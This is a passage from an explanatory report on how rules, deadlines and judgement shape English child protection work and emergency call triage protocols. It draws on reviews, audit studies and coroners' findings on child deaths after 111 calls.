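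The deadlines encouraged teams to get rid of cases. One team leader, who had 50 new contacts to clear by the end of the day, told the researchers that "we are looking to close cases not open them". In one office, on-screen traffic lights showed how much time was left before a case passed its deadline. In another authority, senior managers planned to print weekly graphs of how well staff met the targets, with tables exposing individual failures.

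Staff coped by taking shortcuts. They sent referrals back for more information or passed them to another agency. They routinely classed anonymous reports as malicious, and were often suspicious of reports from neighbours and relatives too. The researchers heard that workers routinely closed reports about children over 13, reasoning that a child of that age must have lived with the problem for a long time and be "quite resilient". One authority automatically sent the parents a letter after each of the first two notifications of domestic violence in a family, and visited only after the third.

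These shortcuts are informal decision tools. "Close it if the child is over 13" is as rigid as any rule in an official manual, and much cruder. Nobody had tested it, and a manager who audited the forms might not have known it existed. Staff still used discretion, but the official rules had pushed them to use it quickly and in bulk, when they knew least about the child.

Some of the improvisation was safer. When staff could not be confident about a child's welfare after seven days, they sometimes logged the assessment as complete to meet the target but kept the case open for review. This probably protected some children, but it also made the performance figures wrong. Lipsky found the same kind of covert discretion among hospital doctors.

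Overlapping groups of researchers reached similar conclusions in other papers. White, Wastell and colleagues (2010), in *When policy o'erleaps itself*, reported that the ICS had disrupted social work and led to various unsafe practices. Broadhurst, Wastell and colleagues (2010), in *Performing 'Initial Assessment'*, argued more cautiously that efforts to increase safety through formal procedures and software "may have had the contrary effect". They looked for what the psychologist James Reason called latent conditions for error, weaknesses that can lie dormant in an organisation for years until they combine with somebody's mistake. A different team, Shaw, Bell and colleagues (2009), evaluated the ICS at four pilot sites in *An exemplary scheme?* and found substantial problems with its statistics, with social workers' experience of it and with how they spent their time.

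This is good evidence about how people worked, but weaker evidence that the ICS made children less safe overall, because watching teams at work does not show how many children came to harm, or how many would have under the old arrangements. These teams had so many referrals that they would have had to ration their attention even without a computer, but the deadlines seem to have made closing cases quickly the easiest way to do it.

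### Peter Connelly, and a rise in referrals

Peter Connelly, first known in the press as "Baby P", died in Haringey in August 2007, aged 17 months. The trial of his mother, her boyfriend and another man ended in November 2008. It exposed serious shortcomings in the borough's child protection services, and an outcry followed.

This time much of the criticism concerned the procedures themselves. The Guardian reported that a £30 million computer system was stifling child protection because filling in forms left too little time for visiting families. UNISON, a trade union with many social workers among its members, told the official inquiry that some staff avoided using the ICS when they could get away with it. The government had again asked Laming to report, and in March 2009 he wrote that many contributors thought a lengthy "tick-box assessment and recording system" was compromising professional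 judgement. By autumn 2010 the government had dropped the mandatory requirements for the ICS, though most authorities were still using systems built to meet them.

None of this shows that the computer system was why Haringey failed to protect Peter. A system can waste a great deal of social workers' time across the country without causing a particular death. The story that software had kept social workers at their desks was attractive in 2008, as the story that careless workers had ignored simple rules was in 2003.

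The outcry seems to have changed what professionals did. Referrals to children's social care in England rose from 547,000 in 2008/09 to about 607,000 the year after, and applications to court for care proceedings rose by 30 percent in a year. LSE's *Creating a safer world for children at risk* attributes the rise in referrals to defensive practice after the harsh reaction to Peter's death. The timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. In Munro's figures, the number of child protection plans, which authorities draw up for children at risk of significant harm, rose only from 34,100 to 35,700, about 1,600 more plans for some 60,000 more referrals. Each extra referral took time that someone might have spent looking more carefully at another child.

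Munro regarded such swings as a recurring pattern. If professionals' accuracy stays the same, lowering the threshold for intervention means that they miss fewer children at risk but disrupt more families who pose little danger. Professionals gradually lowered the threshold after the killing of Maria Colwell in 1973 and other notorious deaths. In the Cleveland affair of 1987, they removed large numbers of children from their homes on suspicion of sexual abuse and faced criticism for intervening too readily. Pressure then grew to avoid unnecessary removals, but the public did not accept that doing so would make another death like Maria Colwell's more likely.

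Only greater accuracy can reduce both kinds of error at once. Munro thought it was rational for agencies to pursue it, but also that doing so had made investigation their central task and led them to give less attention to whether families needed help.

### What Munro wanted to loosen, and what she wanted to keep

Munro's review began in June 2010. The UK Government (2011) stressed that the review, unlike its predecessors, was not an immediate response to a crisis, and gave this as the reason it recommended less prescription. That is plausible, but the government had also asked Munro to remove "unnecessary bureaucracy", so she was always likely to recommend less prescription. Much of her evidence came from practitioners and organisations that chose to respond, and people who find a form useful don't usually write to a government review about it.

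Munro noted that the government's first guidance on child abuse, in 1974, was seven pages long. The 2010 edition was 390 pages long and referred to ten other documents, which added another 424. She thought the reforms had often been sensible individually, but caused problems when the same social worker had to deal with all of them. She also warned against nostalgia, because every one of these reforms was a reaction to serious defects in practice.

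Munro (2011), in the final report of *The Munro Review of Child Protection*, described several benefits of procedures. They spread the knowledge of experienced staff and reduce variation in the service that families receive. They let novices start work before understanding the reason for every step. Experienced workers can use them as a checklist when reviewing a case, particularly after an interruption. Procedures are crucial when people from different agencies have to work together at short notice, because each needs to know what the others will do.

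Her objections arise from the same features. A novice who can follow a procedure without understanding it may never try to understand it. Procedures also handle unusual cases badly, although they work well for typical ones. If an agency writes more procedures to cover the unusual ones, the manual soon becomes too long to use, as happened in Haringey. Even a good procedure takes skill to carry out. A worker may complete every step of an interview with a frightened child and learn nothing because the child doesn't trust the worker.

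Munro concluded that professionals must judge how, or even whether, to follow a procedure in a particular case, and that they can only do this intelligently if they know its purpose. Such wide discretion requires staff who can use it, but she also reported that inexperienced staff were increasingly doing the hardest frontline work, because many authorities had trouble recruiting and keeping social workers. This shortage makes rigid rules more useful for less capable staff, even though it also makes them frustrating for good workers.

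She wanted to keep some rules binding rather than leave everything to the individual. The government would separate these rules, which different professions need in order to work together, from the advice on good practice that had made the guidance so long. A single set of rules would still tell every organisation who was responsible for what, and there would still be clear lines of accountability up to the director of children's services. Qualified social workers would still have to make certain decisions about a child's needs and the plan to meet them.

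She wanted to remove the fixed timescales for assessments, the formal division between an "initial" and a "core" assessment, and forms designed by central government. Different social workers often carried out the two assessments, and the second frequently started over. Staff also too often felt they had to finish a form before a child could receive any help, however obvious or urgent the need. Timeliness would remain a principle, but would apply to the whole process of helping the child.

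Four authorities (Cumbria, Knowsley, Hackney and Westminster) tested greater flexibility during the review. In Westminster and Knowsley, managers and social workers could balance speed against accuracy case by case instead of meeting the national deadlines. Munro saw the trials as illustrating that authorities could use such freedom responsibly. But authorities that volunteer for an experiment under the scrutiny of a national review are not typical, so the trials provide little evidence of how a struggling authority would use that freedom.

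Munro also proposed a different way of judging decisions that go wrong. Her principles, adapted from a list written by chief police officers, include judging a risky decision by its quality and not its outcome, and asking whether professionals of similar experience would have made the same decision in the same circumstances. This addresses hindsight, but it is hard to apply because the reviewer has to reconstruct what the worker knew at the time and set aside what happened afterwards.

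Laming and Munro disagreed less than their reputations suggest. Munro cited Haringey's 13 documents from Laming's report. Victoria needed somebody to do a few obvious things, and nothing in Munro's review suggests that seeing the child should be optional. They differed more in emphasis. Laming wanted to make senior people answerable for whether staff did the basics, whereas Munro was more worried about what an organisation stops noticing once it starts measuring them.

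### Judgement also fails

Looser rules help only if the judgement that replaces them is good. England held local investigations, called serious case reviews, after abuse killed or seriously injured a child. Munro reported that regular analyses of these reviews kept finding the same problems. Professionals focused so much on the parents that they almost overlooked the child. They assessed the dangers of drug use, domestic violence and mental illness poorly, and did not revise their opinion of a family when they should have. An analysis of cases from 2005 to 2007 also found that many practitioners were reluctant to think badly of disadvantaged parents who seemed to be making progress.

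Munro argued that forms and deadlines had done little about these failures of judgement. But workers who are only given more freedom will presumably repeat them. Her remedy was better training and regular supervision in which somebody challenges the worker's reasoning. She warned against adopting only the convenient parts of her proposals, because cutting rules without helping people to learn would not bring the improvements she wanted. She was equally opposed to keeping every rule until authorities had proved they could exercise judgement, because they could not prove this without being allowed to try.

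Three years later, *Clinical Judgement and Decision-Making in Children's Social Work* (Kirkman and Melrose, 2014) reported that social workers who screened referrals still rarely heard what had happened as a result of their decisions. A social worker who never learns which of her closed cases went wrong can do the job for twenty years without getting better at it. Kirkman and Melrose visited five English authorities for the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that applies psychology to public policy. The visits were short (15 person-days in all), but a lack of feedback is easy to notice.

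Kirkman and Melrose found the existing actuarial tools too complicated and little used. They suggested trials of much simpler aids rather than a return to unaided judgement. One example was a short checklist of questions that somebody must have asked before closing a child's case. Something like this was missing in Victoria's case. In authorities where staff used decision tools consistently, even the most experienced people consulted them. The tools were often similar across authorities, so the difference seemed to come from the culture of the organisation. One authority also required a manager to approve any decision not to take a referral further, while a social worker could send a case onward without approval.

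The University of Edinburgh's *Munro Review of Child Protection published* notes that the government responded to all of Munro's recommendations, but that the extent of real change "remains in question".

### When children die despite a score

Predictive risk scores seem to avoid this argument because they add no forms. In May 2016, Illinois's child welfare department signed a $366,000 contract, without competitive bidding, for Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool that Eckerd, a Florida nonprofit, marketed with a commercial partner. The tool gave children scores from 1 to 100, which were supposed to represent their probability of death or serious injury.

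Project Milk Carton (2026), a campaigning newsletter drawing on reporting by the Chicago Tribune and the trade press, reports that the Illinois tool gave more than 4,100 children a probability of at least 90 percent, and gave 369 children under nine a probability of 100 percent. Some children whose deaths became widely known had not been flagged as high risk. The department's director, B.J. Walker, ended the programme in December 2017 because it was not reliably identifying the cases that mattered most. *Predictive analytics in child protection* (Munro, 2019) lists the tool among those that agencies had dropped over concerns about accuracy or ethics.

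The scores were clearly not probabilities. If they had been, about 3,700 or more of those 4,100 children would have gone on to die or suffer serious injury. A tool that exaggerates every probability can still give a manager some help in deciding whom to visit first if it ranks families in roughly the right order. But when 369 young children share the maximum score, she can't use it to choose among them. Scores like these can also cause alert fatigue.

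The missed deaths are weaker evidence, though more damning to read about. Reporters found them by starting from children who had died, as an inquiry does. Any tool with sensitivity below 100 percent will miss some children who die, even if it saves many others. To know whether Rapid Safety Feedback was worse than the caseworkers it was meant to help, the department would have needed to take all the children who died or were seriously injured and compare how many the tool had flagged with how many its staff had already been worried about.

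Los Angeles County tested Project AURA, an earlier model than the one it uses now, on a whole set of cases. It developed the model with the software firm SAS. According to Project Milk Carton's account of the county's 2017 report, the pilot, which ended in October 2014, identified 171 cases at the highest risk and produced 3,829 false positives, so about 4 percent of its 4,000 flags were correct. The county concluded that so many false alarms could overwhelm a system unable to respond to them, and stopped pursuing the project.

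Those two numbers measure the burden of false alarms but not the model's sensitivity, because they leave out the high-risk cases it did not flag. A positive predictive value of 4 percent could still be useful if a flag only prompted a supervisor to spend ten minutes reading a file. Reading 4,000 files to find 171 children in serious danger might be worthwhile, but 4 percent would be a very poor basis for 4,000 investigations. Even New York's more thorough reviews, at 200 or 300 a month, would take over a year to cover that many cases. The county's later model has a far higher positive predictive value, but it predicts placement in foster care, which is much more common than death or serious injury.

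Agencies will also find it hard to learn from a score's mistakes while they are using it. As Munro pointed out in 2019, if a high prediction leads a court to remove a child, nobody finds out whether the child would have been harmed at home. A correct warning and a false alarm can therefore look the same in the records, whereas a child's death after a low score is plainly visible.

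## How do emergency call protocols direct the call taker?

An emergency call taker may have only two minutes with a frightened caller, so a triage protocol has to guide the call taker mainly by the order and wording of its questions.

Suppose a father rings at two in the morning about his three-year-old daughter. She has had a cold all week and has woken up breathing fast. She is awake and crying, and can say two or three words between breaths. He thinks she looks pale but isn't sure because the light is poor.

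Call centres handle emergency medical calls in one of three main ways. In the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), an American commercial product launched in 1979, the call taker reads out set questions and software assigns a code. In NHS Pathways, each answer determines the next question. In criteria-based dispatch, which is common in the Nordic countries, the call taker chooses the priority with the help of a written guide. *The potential of new prediction models for emergency medical dispatch prioritisation* describes the Swedish guide as an adaptation of a Norwegian one that grew out of the MPDS. In England, ambulance services must use either the MPDS or NHS Pathways for 999 calls, as NHS England (2026) explained to a coroner in March.

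### The MPDS: set questions and a code

The call taker first establishes whether the girl is awake and breathing. If the father did not know whether she was breathing, the call taker would have to treat her as not breathing until proven otherwise. In England this would mean a Category 1 response, the most urgent (NHS England, 2026, letter of 3 July). This girl is clearly breathing, so the call taker moves on to the protocol for breathing problems and checks for signs such as difficulty speaking between breaths.

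The software turns the answers into a code. The first number identifies the protocol, a letter gives the level, and a last number gives the specific finding. The girl's code would begin with 6-D, which stands for breathing problems with severe distress. There are about 900 such codes, according to Scott and Clawson (2026), in *Does The MPDS Over-Triage?*

Each ambulance service decides which vehicle to send for each code and how fast it should travel, so a 6-D call may bring a different crew in Quebec than in London. According to *Determinant Codes Versus Response*, a textbook extract (Clawson and Dernocoeur, 2001), a service may change the response attached to a code if its medical director approves. It may not alter the codes or the questions, but it can propose changes to the academy that maintains them. During a call, the textbook always allows the call taker to send a higher level of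 response than the recommended one without anyone else's consent. She may send a lower one only if the patient's symptoms or situation have since improved.

The textbook is 25 years old, but Jeff Clawson, the doctor who devised the system, still defends the preference behind this rule. He and Scott compare triage to putting in golf, where hitting the ball past the hole is sometimes acceptable but a ball that stops short can never go in.

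Call takers have little room to choose a weaker response, as the rules on resuscitation show. If a call taker giving CPR instructions hears details suggesting that the patient is already dead, she must continue unless the details match signs on a list approved by the service's medical director. One such sign is a body that is cold and stiff in a warm room. Even when the details match, she must ask a further safety question before she stops. She considers such details only if the caller volunteers them.

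Fixed questions make compliance fairly easy to check, because an auditor can play the recording and compare it with the script. NHS England's *2026/27 ambulance emergency and urgent care service specification* (2025) requires each 999 service to carry out the quality assurance specified in the licence for whichever of the two triage tools it uses.

### NHS Pathways: branching questions and a clinician behind them

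If the father's answers indicate severe breathlessness, the opening questions of NHS Pathways lead straight to an ambulance. If the girl is less distressed, the call taker goes on to the body map and the questions behind it, and might reach a disposition such as "speak to GP within 1 hour". NHS Pathways' *Regulation 28 Report to prevent future deaths* explains that the system uses "speak to" instead of "contact" when someone with a high level of clinical expertise should work out what care the patient needs and how soon. This disposition therefore passes that decision to a doctor.

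Call takers using NHS Pathways have more freedom over wording than those using the MPDS. Almost every question comes with supporting information, which they use to probe. Probing means asking follow-up questions until they are confident that the answer they select matches what the caller means. For example, the notes for one breathing question explain where to look for grey or blue skin, including on people with darker skin. NHS England regards probing as the feature that distinguishes NHS Pathways from systems with a fixed script. The call taker can also go back and correct an earlier answer if the girl's breathing changes during the call.

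The call taker still can't override the disposition herself, so she has to involve a clinician if she thinks it is wrong. In a letter of 1 July 2026, NHS England (2026) said she must also do so when medicines, medical procedures or unfamiliar terms complicate the call, the information is ambiguous, she has reached the limits of her knowledge, or the call includes three "not sure" answers. She can ask for advice or make an "early exit", which transfers the caller. The training motto is "If in doubt, shout". The licence requires clinical support around the clock, and NHS England (2026) added in August that call takers must be able to reach it immediately during live calls.

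This arrangement works only if a clinician is free. NHS England designs the protocol as if there were no delays and leaves local managers to deal with them. If the call taker hands over the father's call on a busy night, his daughter might have to wait in a queue.

Clinicians can raise or lower the response that the algorithm recommends. In 999 services, they also have a formal role in reducing responses, whether the service uses NHS Pathways or the MPDS. Under the 2026/27 specification, any call that needs a response but not an immediate ambulance must go through a rapid review ("clinical navigation"), a fuller remote assessment ("clinical validation"), or both. Services should hold off dispatching an ambulance to suitable calls while this happens. For example, a protocol may recommend an ambulance for the girl, and a nurse may then decide that an urgent appointment would be better. Like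 the call taker, the nurse must use a decision support system.

The MPDS and NHS Pathways sometimes use different thresholds. When a patient is unconscious, an MPDS call taker may time the breaths with the caller's help. If the gaps are longer than eight seconds, they count as agonal breathing, the gasping that can accompany cardiac arrest, and the call taker starts CPR instructions. The equivalent limit in NHS Pathways is ten seconds, so a patient who breathes every nine seconds would fail only the MPDS test. NHS Pathways training reduces this difference, because call takers learn to start CPR if they have any doubt that an unconscious patient is breathing normally.

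Auditing NHS Pathways calls takes more judgement than checking a script, because the auditor has to decide whether the call taker probed well. Services must audit calls every month. South East Coast Ambulance Service's *Telephone Triage Audit and Practice Development* (2025) sets a standard of one recorded call and five live ones a month for new staff, staff with performance problems and those who take fewer than 200 calls. The standard for everyone else is one recorded call and two live ones. If live audits are impossible, auditors use only recordings, five a month for the first group and three for everyone else.

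A score below 86 percent on the full audit is a fail. Staff can appeal against a failed audit, and two other auditors then mark the call again. An auditor who hears something dangerous during a live call must step in and take the call over if necessary.

Three audits a month cover at most 1.5 percent of an established call taker's calls. That is probably enough to notice that she habitually skips a question, but not to catch a rare mistake.

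### Criteria-based dispatch: a guide for someone who decides

In Oslo, a nurse or paramedic would answer the father's call, as described in *Frequent contacts to Emergency Medical Services (EMS)*. She would use the Norwegian Index for Medical Emergency Assistance, a set of cards organised by symptom. *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval* (Ellensen, Wisborg and colleagues, 2016) describes how it works. The operator starts with a page on the patient's location, consciousness and situation. If there is time, she picks a card, which lists criteria from the most urgent to the least. She turns each criterion into a question in her own words and works down the list until one fits. That criterion sets the colour (red for acute, yellow for urgent, green for neither) and the matching response.

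The Index is written for operators with medical knowledge and is meant to supplement their experience. The operator decides what help the girl needs and how urgently, so in practice she can set a higher or lower priority than the guide suggests without anyone's consent. Because no software has calculated a priority, there may be no record that she departed from the guide.

Criteria-based dispatch doesn't always involve clinicians, though. In most of Sweden, the operators who use the Swedish version, the Medical Index, need no formal medical education. They train for six months and must recertify every year. According to *Stay Calm and Pick Up Signs to Understand the Cause*, three regions in the middle of the country give all their calls to nurses because managers there think nurses' greater competence makes the service safer.

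Clinicians like the freedom a guide allows, but that freedom makes its use hard to audit. An operator who never asked about a criterion may have forgotten it or ruled it out from something the caller said. Ellensen and colleagues therefore counted information that callers volunteered as well as answers to questions when they listened to 299 recorded calls from seven Norwegian centres, made in August 2011. In 83 percent of calls, operators had confirmed within a minute whether the patient was conscious. In 64 percent, they had accounted for every criterion more urgent than the one they chose, and in a quarter they had missed at least two.

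The researchers' overall adherence score of 80 percent is a little generous, because they allowed one missed criterion. They also concluded that failing to use the cards properly delays ambulances, but the delay may come from the kind of call rather than the missed criteria. The median time to dispatch was 2 minutes 17 seconds when operators had covered every criterion and 3 minutes 48 seconds when they had missed two or more. However, yellow criteria come below red ones, so an operator who ends on yellow has had more chances to miss something, and yellow calls take longer to dispatch anyway.

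In cardiac arrest calls, where skipping a question is most dangerous, set questions seem to help only slightly. Ellensen and colleagues cite a 2014 comparison in which call takers clarified whether the patient was conscious in 100 percent of these calls with the MPDS in Richmond, in the United States, and in 97 percent with the Norwegian guide.

### Rewording, probing and steering

Callers often don't answer in a form the software accepts. A father asked about his daughter's colour may say that she isn't herself. *‘Primary care sensitive’ situations that result in an ambulance attendance*, a close analysis of talk in recorded 999 calls, found that either-or questions could cause particular trouble. Call takers departed slightly from the script until they had an answer they could enter.

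Most of the callers in that study were ringing about somebody else. When they couldn't answer a question, they could express their uncertainty in a way that protected their case for urgent help. This is not necessarily dishonest, since a parent who says "I can't tell, but she's never been like this" is giving real information, even if it matches none of the listed answers. *Interactional Misalignment in the UK NHS111 Healthcare Telephone Triage Service* treated the same difficulty as a possible hidden risk in the 111 service.

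Rewording a question helps when it gives the caller a better way to find out the answer. The father can answer "Are her lips the same colour as yours?" by looking. "But her colour's all right, is it?" invites him to agree, and the call taker may then enter "normal" for a child who is turning blue. The record on the screen would not show which wording was used, which is a good reason to audit the recording as well as the data.

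Leaving out a question altogether is riskier. In a Dutch study cited by Ellensen and colleagues, call takers failed to recognise cardiac arrests mainly because they had not asked whether, or how, the patient was breathing. Three-month survival was 5 percent when they missed the arrest and 14 percent when they recognised it. Staff may not know how much they leave out. In an earlier Norwegian study of calls about impaired consciousness and intoxication, 99 percent of operators said they used the Index, but recordings showed that they had clarified the patient's level of consciousness in only 64 percent of contacts.

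A protocol can be designed to tolerate some poor choices of pathway. If a child has a fever, a headache and a rash, the call taker may not know which to choose as the main symptom. NHS Pathways therefore repeats one check in more than 100 pathways, so that she can still reach it after a poor choice. The check is whether a patient who is too ill for normal activities has a rash that does not fade when pressed.

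Repetition does not help with information that no question in the protocol directly covers. Suppose a hospital had recently discharged the girl and told her parents what to do if she became breathless again. NHS Pathways has a separate route for patients with such a plan, but the call taker has to realise that it applies. NHS England said in August 2026 that it was reviewing the training so that staff would consider this route even if the caller does not mention the history.

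### How often do protocols get the priority right?

The most direct comparison is a Swedish study, *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy* (Torlén, Kurland and colleagues, 2017). It tested the Medical Index against RETTS-A, a prototype based on the triage scale that most Swedish emergency departments use. Actors played callers in 26 scenarios based on real recordings, and an expert panel had already decided the right priority for each. Fifty-three working call takers handled half the scenarios with each protocol, in random order. The Medical Index has three priority levels and RETTS-A has four, so the researchers also analysed RETTS-A with its top two levels merged.

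| | Medical Index | RETTS-A | RETTS-A, top two levels merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct priority | 55% | 48% | 66% |
| Priority too high | 38% | 29% | not reported |
| Priority too low | 6% | 23% | not reported |
| Sensitivity for the top level | 83% | 54% | 79% |

The merger reverses the ranking in the prototype's favour, but this does not show that the prototype is better. The study's figures imply that 446 of the 644 RETTS-A calls, or 69 percent, belonged in the merged top level, so a call taker who put every call there would have scored better than 66 percent. The figures also imply that call takers placed 94 of those 446 calls too low. Even after the merger, they still gave at least 15 percent of all RETTS-A calls too low a priority, compared with 6 percent for the Medical Index. For the breathless girl, the risk of getting too low a priority matters more than overall accuracy.

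RETTS-A was at a disadvantage because the call takers had typically used the Medical Index for years, but had only written material and a 30-minute session to learn the RETTS-A prototype. They might have done better with it after six months. Neither protocol performed well, even in a quiet test centre with cooperative actors.

In the largest recent study, *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system*, Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues (2025) compared the MPDS priority set during the call with the paramedics' later decision on how quickly to take the patient to hospital, for 96,099 dispatches around Quebec City. With the standard MPDS levels, sensitivity was 90.0 percent, so one urgent patient in ten got a non-urgent priority. Specificity was 32.6 percent, and the priority was correct in 44.2 percent of all cases. The researchers report overtriage of 74.7 percent,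 which matches the share of patients with an urgent priority who turned out to be stable, and undertriage of 7.2 percent, which matches the share of patients with a non-urgent priority who turned out to need urgent transport. By their own definitions, these figures should instead be shares of all stable patients and all urgent patients, respectively.

Quebec uses its own priority levels, which missed fewer urgent patients (sensitivity was 94.5 percent) but were correct less often (in 39.1 percent of cases). In 2023 the province raised the priority of 102 codes and lowered that of 24. Call takers then missed fewer urgent patients but sent urgent responses to stable patients more often, the same trade-off that Munro described in child protection.

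Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025), staff of the academy that maintains the MPDS, objected in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error* that the study wrongly treated three different levels as equally "urgent". They pointed out that a 50-year-old with chest pain needs a prompt heart assessment even if nothing turns out to be wrong. They have an obvious interest in the result, but their point is fair, because a call taker has to respond to a risk, and a reassuring examination later doesn't show that there was no risk.

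It does not explain the whole finding, however. Even in Quebec's most urgent category, which is for immediate threats to life, paramedics judged 51 percent of patients to be stable, and in the next category 67.5 percent. The study also left out nearly 31,000 calls that were cancelled or in which the patient refused transport. Many of these were presumably minor, so the true proportion of unnecessary urgent responses may be higher.

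Clinicians using a guide also send too much help. *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* examined 3,633 patients in the Oslo area and found a sensitivity of 85 percent and a specificity of only 11 percent for serious injury. The patients all came from a national trauma registry, which probably leaves out many trivial injuries that operators correctly gave a low priority, so the specificity isn't comparable with Quebec's.

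For NHS Pathways, the most informative study compares the people who use it. Lewis, Simpson and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*, analysed 972,221 calls about children in Yorkshire and the Humber between 2014 and 2017. When only a non-clinical call taker handled the call, 0.9 percent of families received advice to look after the child at home. When a clinician was involved, 31 percent did. Ambulance recommendations fell from 5.3 percent to 2.4 percent. (The researchers describe clinicians as 45 times as likely to recommend home care, but 45 is a ratio of odds. The raw percentages differ by a factor of about 33.)

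There was little sign that the clinicians put children at risk by giving more reassurance. Children whom they advised to stay at home were less likely to go to an emergency department within two days than children who got the same advice from a non-clinical call taker, and those who did go were not significantly more likely to need admission. Hospitals were also somewhat more likely to admit the children whom clinicians sent to an emergency department, which suggests that clinicians were better at identifying the sickest.

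The calls were not assigned at random. Clinicians generally spoke to families after a call taker had started the triage, and they may have received calls in which home care was more often the right answer. The researchers adjusted for age, deprivation, the type of problem and the time of the call, but they could not adjust for cues that worried the call taker, such as a father's tone of voice.

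## What did investigations find when children died after calls to 111 and 999?

When a child dies after a call to 111 or 999, investigators can play the recording and compare what the parent said with what the call taker entered. Coroners publish much of what they learn. If an inquest in England and Wales reveals a continuing risk to life, the coroner must send a prevention of future deaths report to an organisation that could reduce the risk. The organisation has 56 days to set out what it will do or explain why it will do nothing.

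HSJ's *Young children among 11 deaths sparking concerns over 111/999 software* counted 11 such reports since 2015 that raised safety concerns about NHS Pathways. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from that count, because the system handles over 2.5 million assessments a month and coroners see only cases that ended in death. But the individual cases are good evidence of how a call can go wrong.

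### William Mead and the answer "No"

William Mead was 12 months old when he died in Cornwall on 14 December 2014. A streptococcal infection had caused pneumonia, an abscess in his left lung and finally septicaemia (blood poisoning). The NHS at first thought he had died of natural causes and dropped its serious incident investigation. It restarted the investigation after an inquest in June 2015 identified missed opportunities to save him. NHS England's *Root Cause Analysis Investigation Report* (2016) goes through the 111 call question by question.

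William's mother, Melissa Mead, rang at about four o'clock on the afternoon before he died. He had been vomiting, so the call taker chose the pathway for vomiting. When the call taker asked whether he was fighting for every breath, she said no, but added that his breathing was slightly more laboured, that he had an inhaler and that he had been coughing for two or three weeks. The call taker did not ask enough about these points to find out what they meant.

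The call taker also asked whether William was limp or floppy. His mother replied that he wasn't floppy but he was limp, and that if you picked up his arm it flopped down. Taken literally, her answer was yes, but the call taker did not follow it up.

Another question was whether William had been crying for more than an hour. She said 45 minutes, and that he was calmer now, so the call taker entered "No". She also mentioned that he was just staring into space, which might have been a reason to consult a clinician. William can be heard crying in the background throughout the recording. The investigators thought a clinician might have recognised the cry of a child in distress, but no question in the software covered it.

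The urgency of William's consultation depended on the answer to a question about abdominal pain. Early in the call, the call taker had typed a summary that described him as in severe pain, although his mother never said so. When the call taker later reached the abdominal pain question in the vomiting pathway, the mother gave no clear yes, and the call taker selected "No". This led to a consultation within six hours, whereas "Yes" would have made it two. "Not sure" would also have led to six hours, even though a one-year-old cannot say where it hurts. The investigators accepted that "No" matched the mother's answers, but they also expected the call taker to consider the earlier notes and the crying, which might have justified a "Yes".

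The fall in William's temperature was an important sign, but it could not have affected the result, however carefully the call taker chose the answers. He had had a high temperature for a day and a half, and by the time of the call it was lower than expected. A sharp fall can be a warning of sepsis, the body's dangerous overreaction to an infection. NHS Pathways included questions about fevers that had lasted three days or had come back after three days, but it had no way to record a fall.

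It is hard to know how much the difference between two hours and six mattered. An out-of-hours GP rang back at 6.52 pm, only about 40 minutes after a two-hour limit would have expired. By then William was in bed and seemed peaceful. The investigators believed that a doctor who rang within two hours would have heard him crying and sent him to hospital, but they admitted that this was speculation.

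The investigators found no serious failings in the call taker's decisions, but they listed several missed opportunities. The training helps to explain both findings. Call takers were taught not to deviate from the questions, but also to probe the answers. In principle, they can do both by reading out a question as written and then asking a follow-up, but the script doesn't show which answers need one. A call taker has to notice that "slightly more laboured" is not an ordinary "no", and staff who have learned to keep to the script may well treat any "no" as permission to move on.

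The investigators also thought the call taker should have recognised a "complex call", the NHS Pathways term for a call that needs a clinician's help, because the mother had described so many apparently unrelated problems.

### The doctors had no script

Several doctors missed William's illness too. GPs at his practice saw him with a persistent cough on 13 October, 12 November and 21 November. The investigators thought that, given this pattern, the GPs should have considered antibiotics, a chest X-ray or a referral to a paediatrician. One GP prescribed the inhaler, which the investigators considered inappropriate at his age, and nobody arranged to check whether it was working.

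On Friday 12 December, the day before the 111 call, William's temperature reached 40 degrees. The GP examined his chest and circulation but did not take his heart rate, and told his father that it was "nothing grisly". A national guideline for feverish children uses a traffic-light system, in which a raised heart rate would have counted as amber. The investigators concluded that the GP should have referred William to hospital.

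The out-of-hours GP who rang on Saturday evening could not see the practice's records. He offered a clinic appointment, but when William's mother asked for his professional opinion, he advised her to let William sleep. He did not recognise the significance of the fall in temperature, and the investigators thought that many other GPs wouldn't have either. A call taker with a few weeks' training would have been less likely still to spot it, even with complete freedom to depart from the script.

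The investigators concluded that William would probably have survived if any of these people had acted differently.

In response, NHS England (2016) delayed a software release to add new questions, including whether a severely ill child under five had cold extremities. A cool or clammy baby under one would now be referred to an emergency department within an hour, or for more urgent care, even without other symptoms. Confusion in a child aged one to five would lead at least to urgent primary care within two hours. William had turned one 16 days before the call, so the rule for babies would not have covered him, though his staring into space might have counted as confusion.

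NHS England also widened the range of calls that staff should pass to a clinician, and wanted staff to make sure that the caller accepted the disposition as reasonable. The ambulance trust that ran the 111 service trained its call takers to ask probing questions and recognise complex calls.

### Hannah Royle, who could not answer the questions

William's case suggests that a call taker followed the script too closely, whereas Hannah Royle's suggests that one did not follow it closely enough. Hannah was 16 and autistic, with a severe learning disability, and did not speak. Her father rang 111 at 3.15 pm on 20 June 2020, after she had begun vomiting. He chose 111 because he did not want to burden 999 during the pandemic. The service told him that a primary care clinician would be in touch within 12 hours.

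Her mother rang again at about six. Hannah was still retching and could not keep fluids down, her abdomen was "tight as a drum", and her mother feared a blockage. Hannah's stomach had twisted. The call taker started the pathway for abdominal pain, reached three "not sure" answers and consulted a clinical adviser, who said to ask more questions. The call taker then asked Hannah's mother to take her to hospital. Hannah's heart stopped on the way, and her mother gave her CPR in the car. Surgeons untwisted the stomach, but lack of oxygen had irreversibly damaged her brain. She died on 1 July.

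In *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Deaths*, the coroner, Henderson, recorded that Hannah died of natural causes contributed to by neglect. She described both calls as "significantly non-compliant". The call takers had not completed the algorithm correctly, had not taken account of Hannah's inability to speak, and had not recognised that the case was complex, although her parents had given them enough information to do so.

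Henderson also blamed the tool because she thought it made no allowance for disability and its questions about abdominal pain were too crude for the range of illnesses that cause it. NHS Digital (2021), the public body that then managed NHS Pathways, disagreed. Its review, carried out with two medical royal colleges, found the questions robust. It argued that the call takers should not have used that pathway for Hannah, because both calls should have gone to a clinician.

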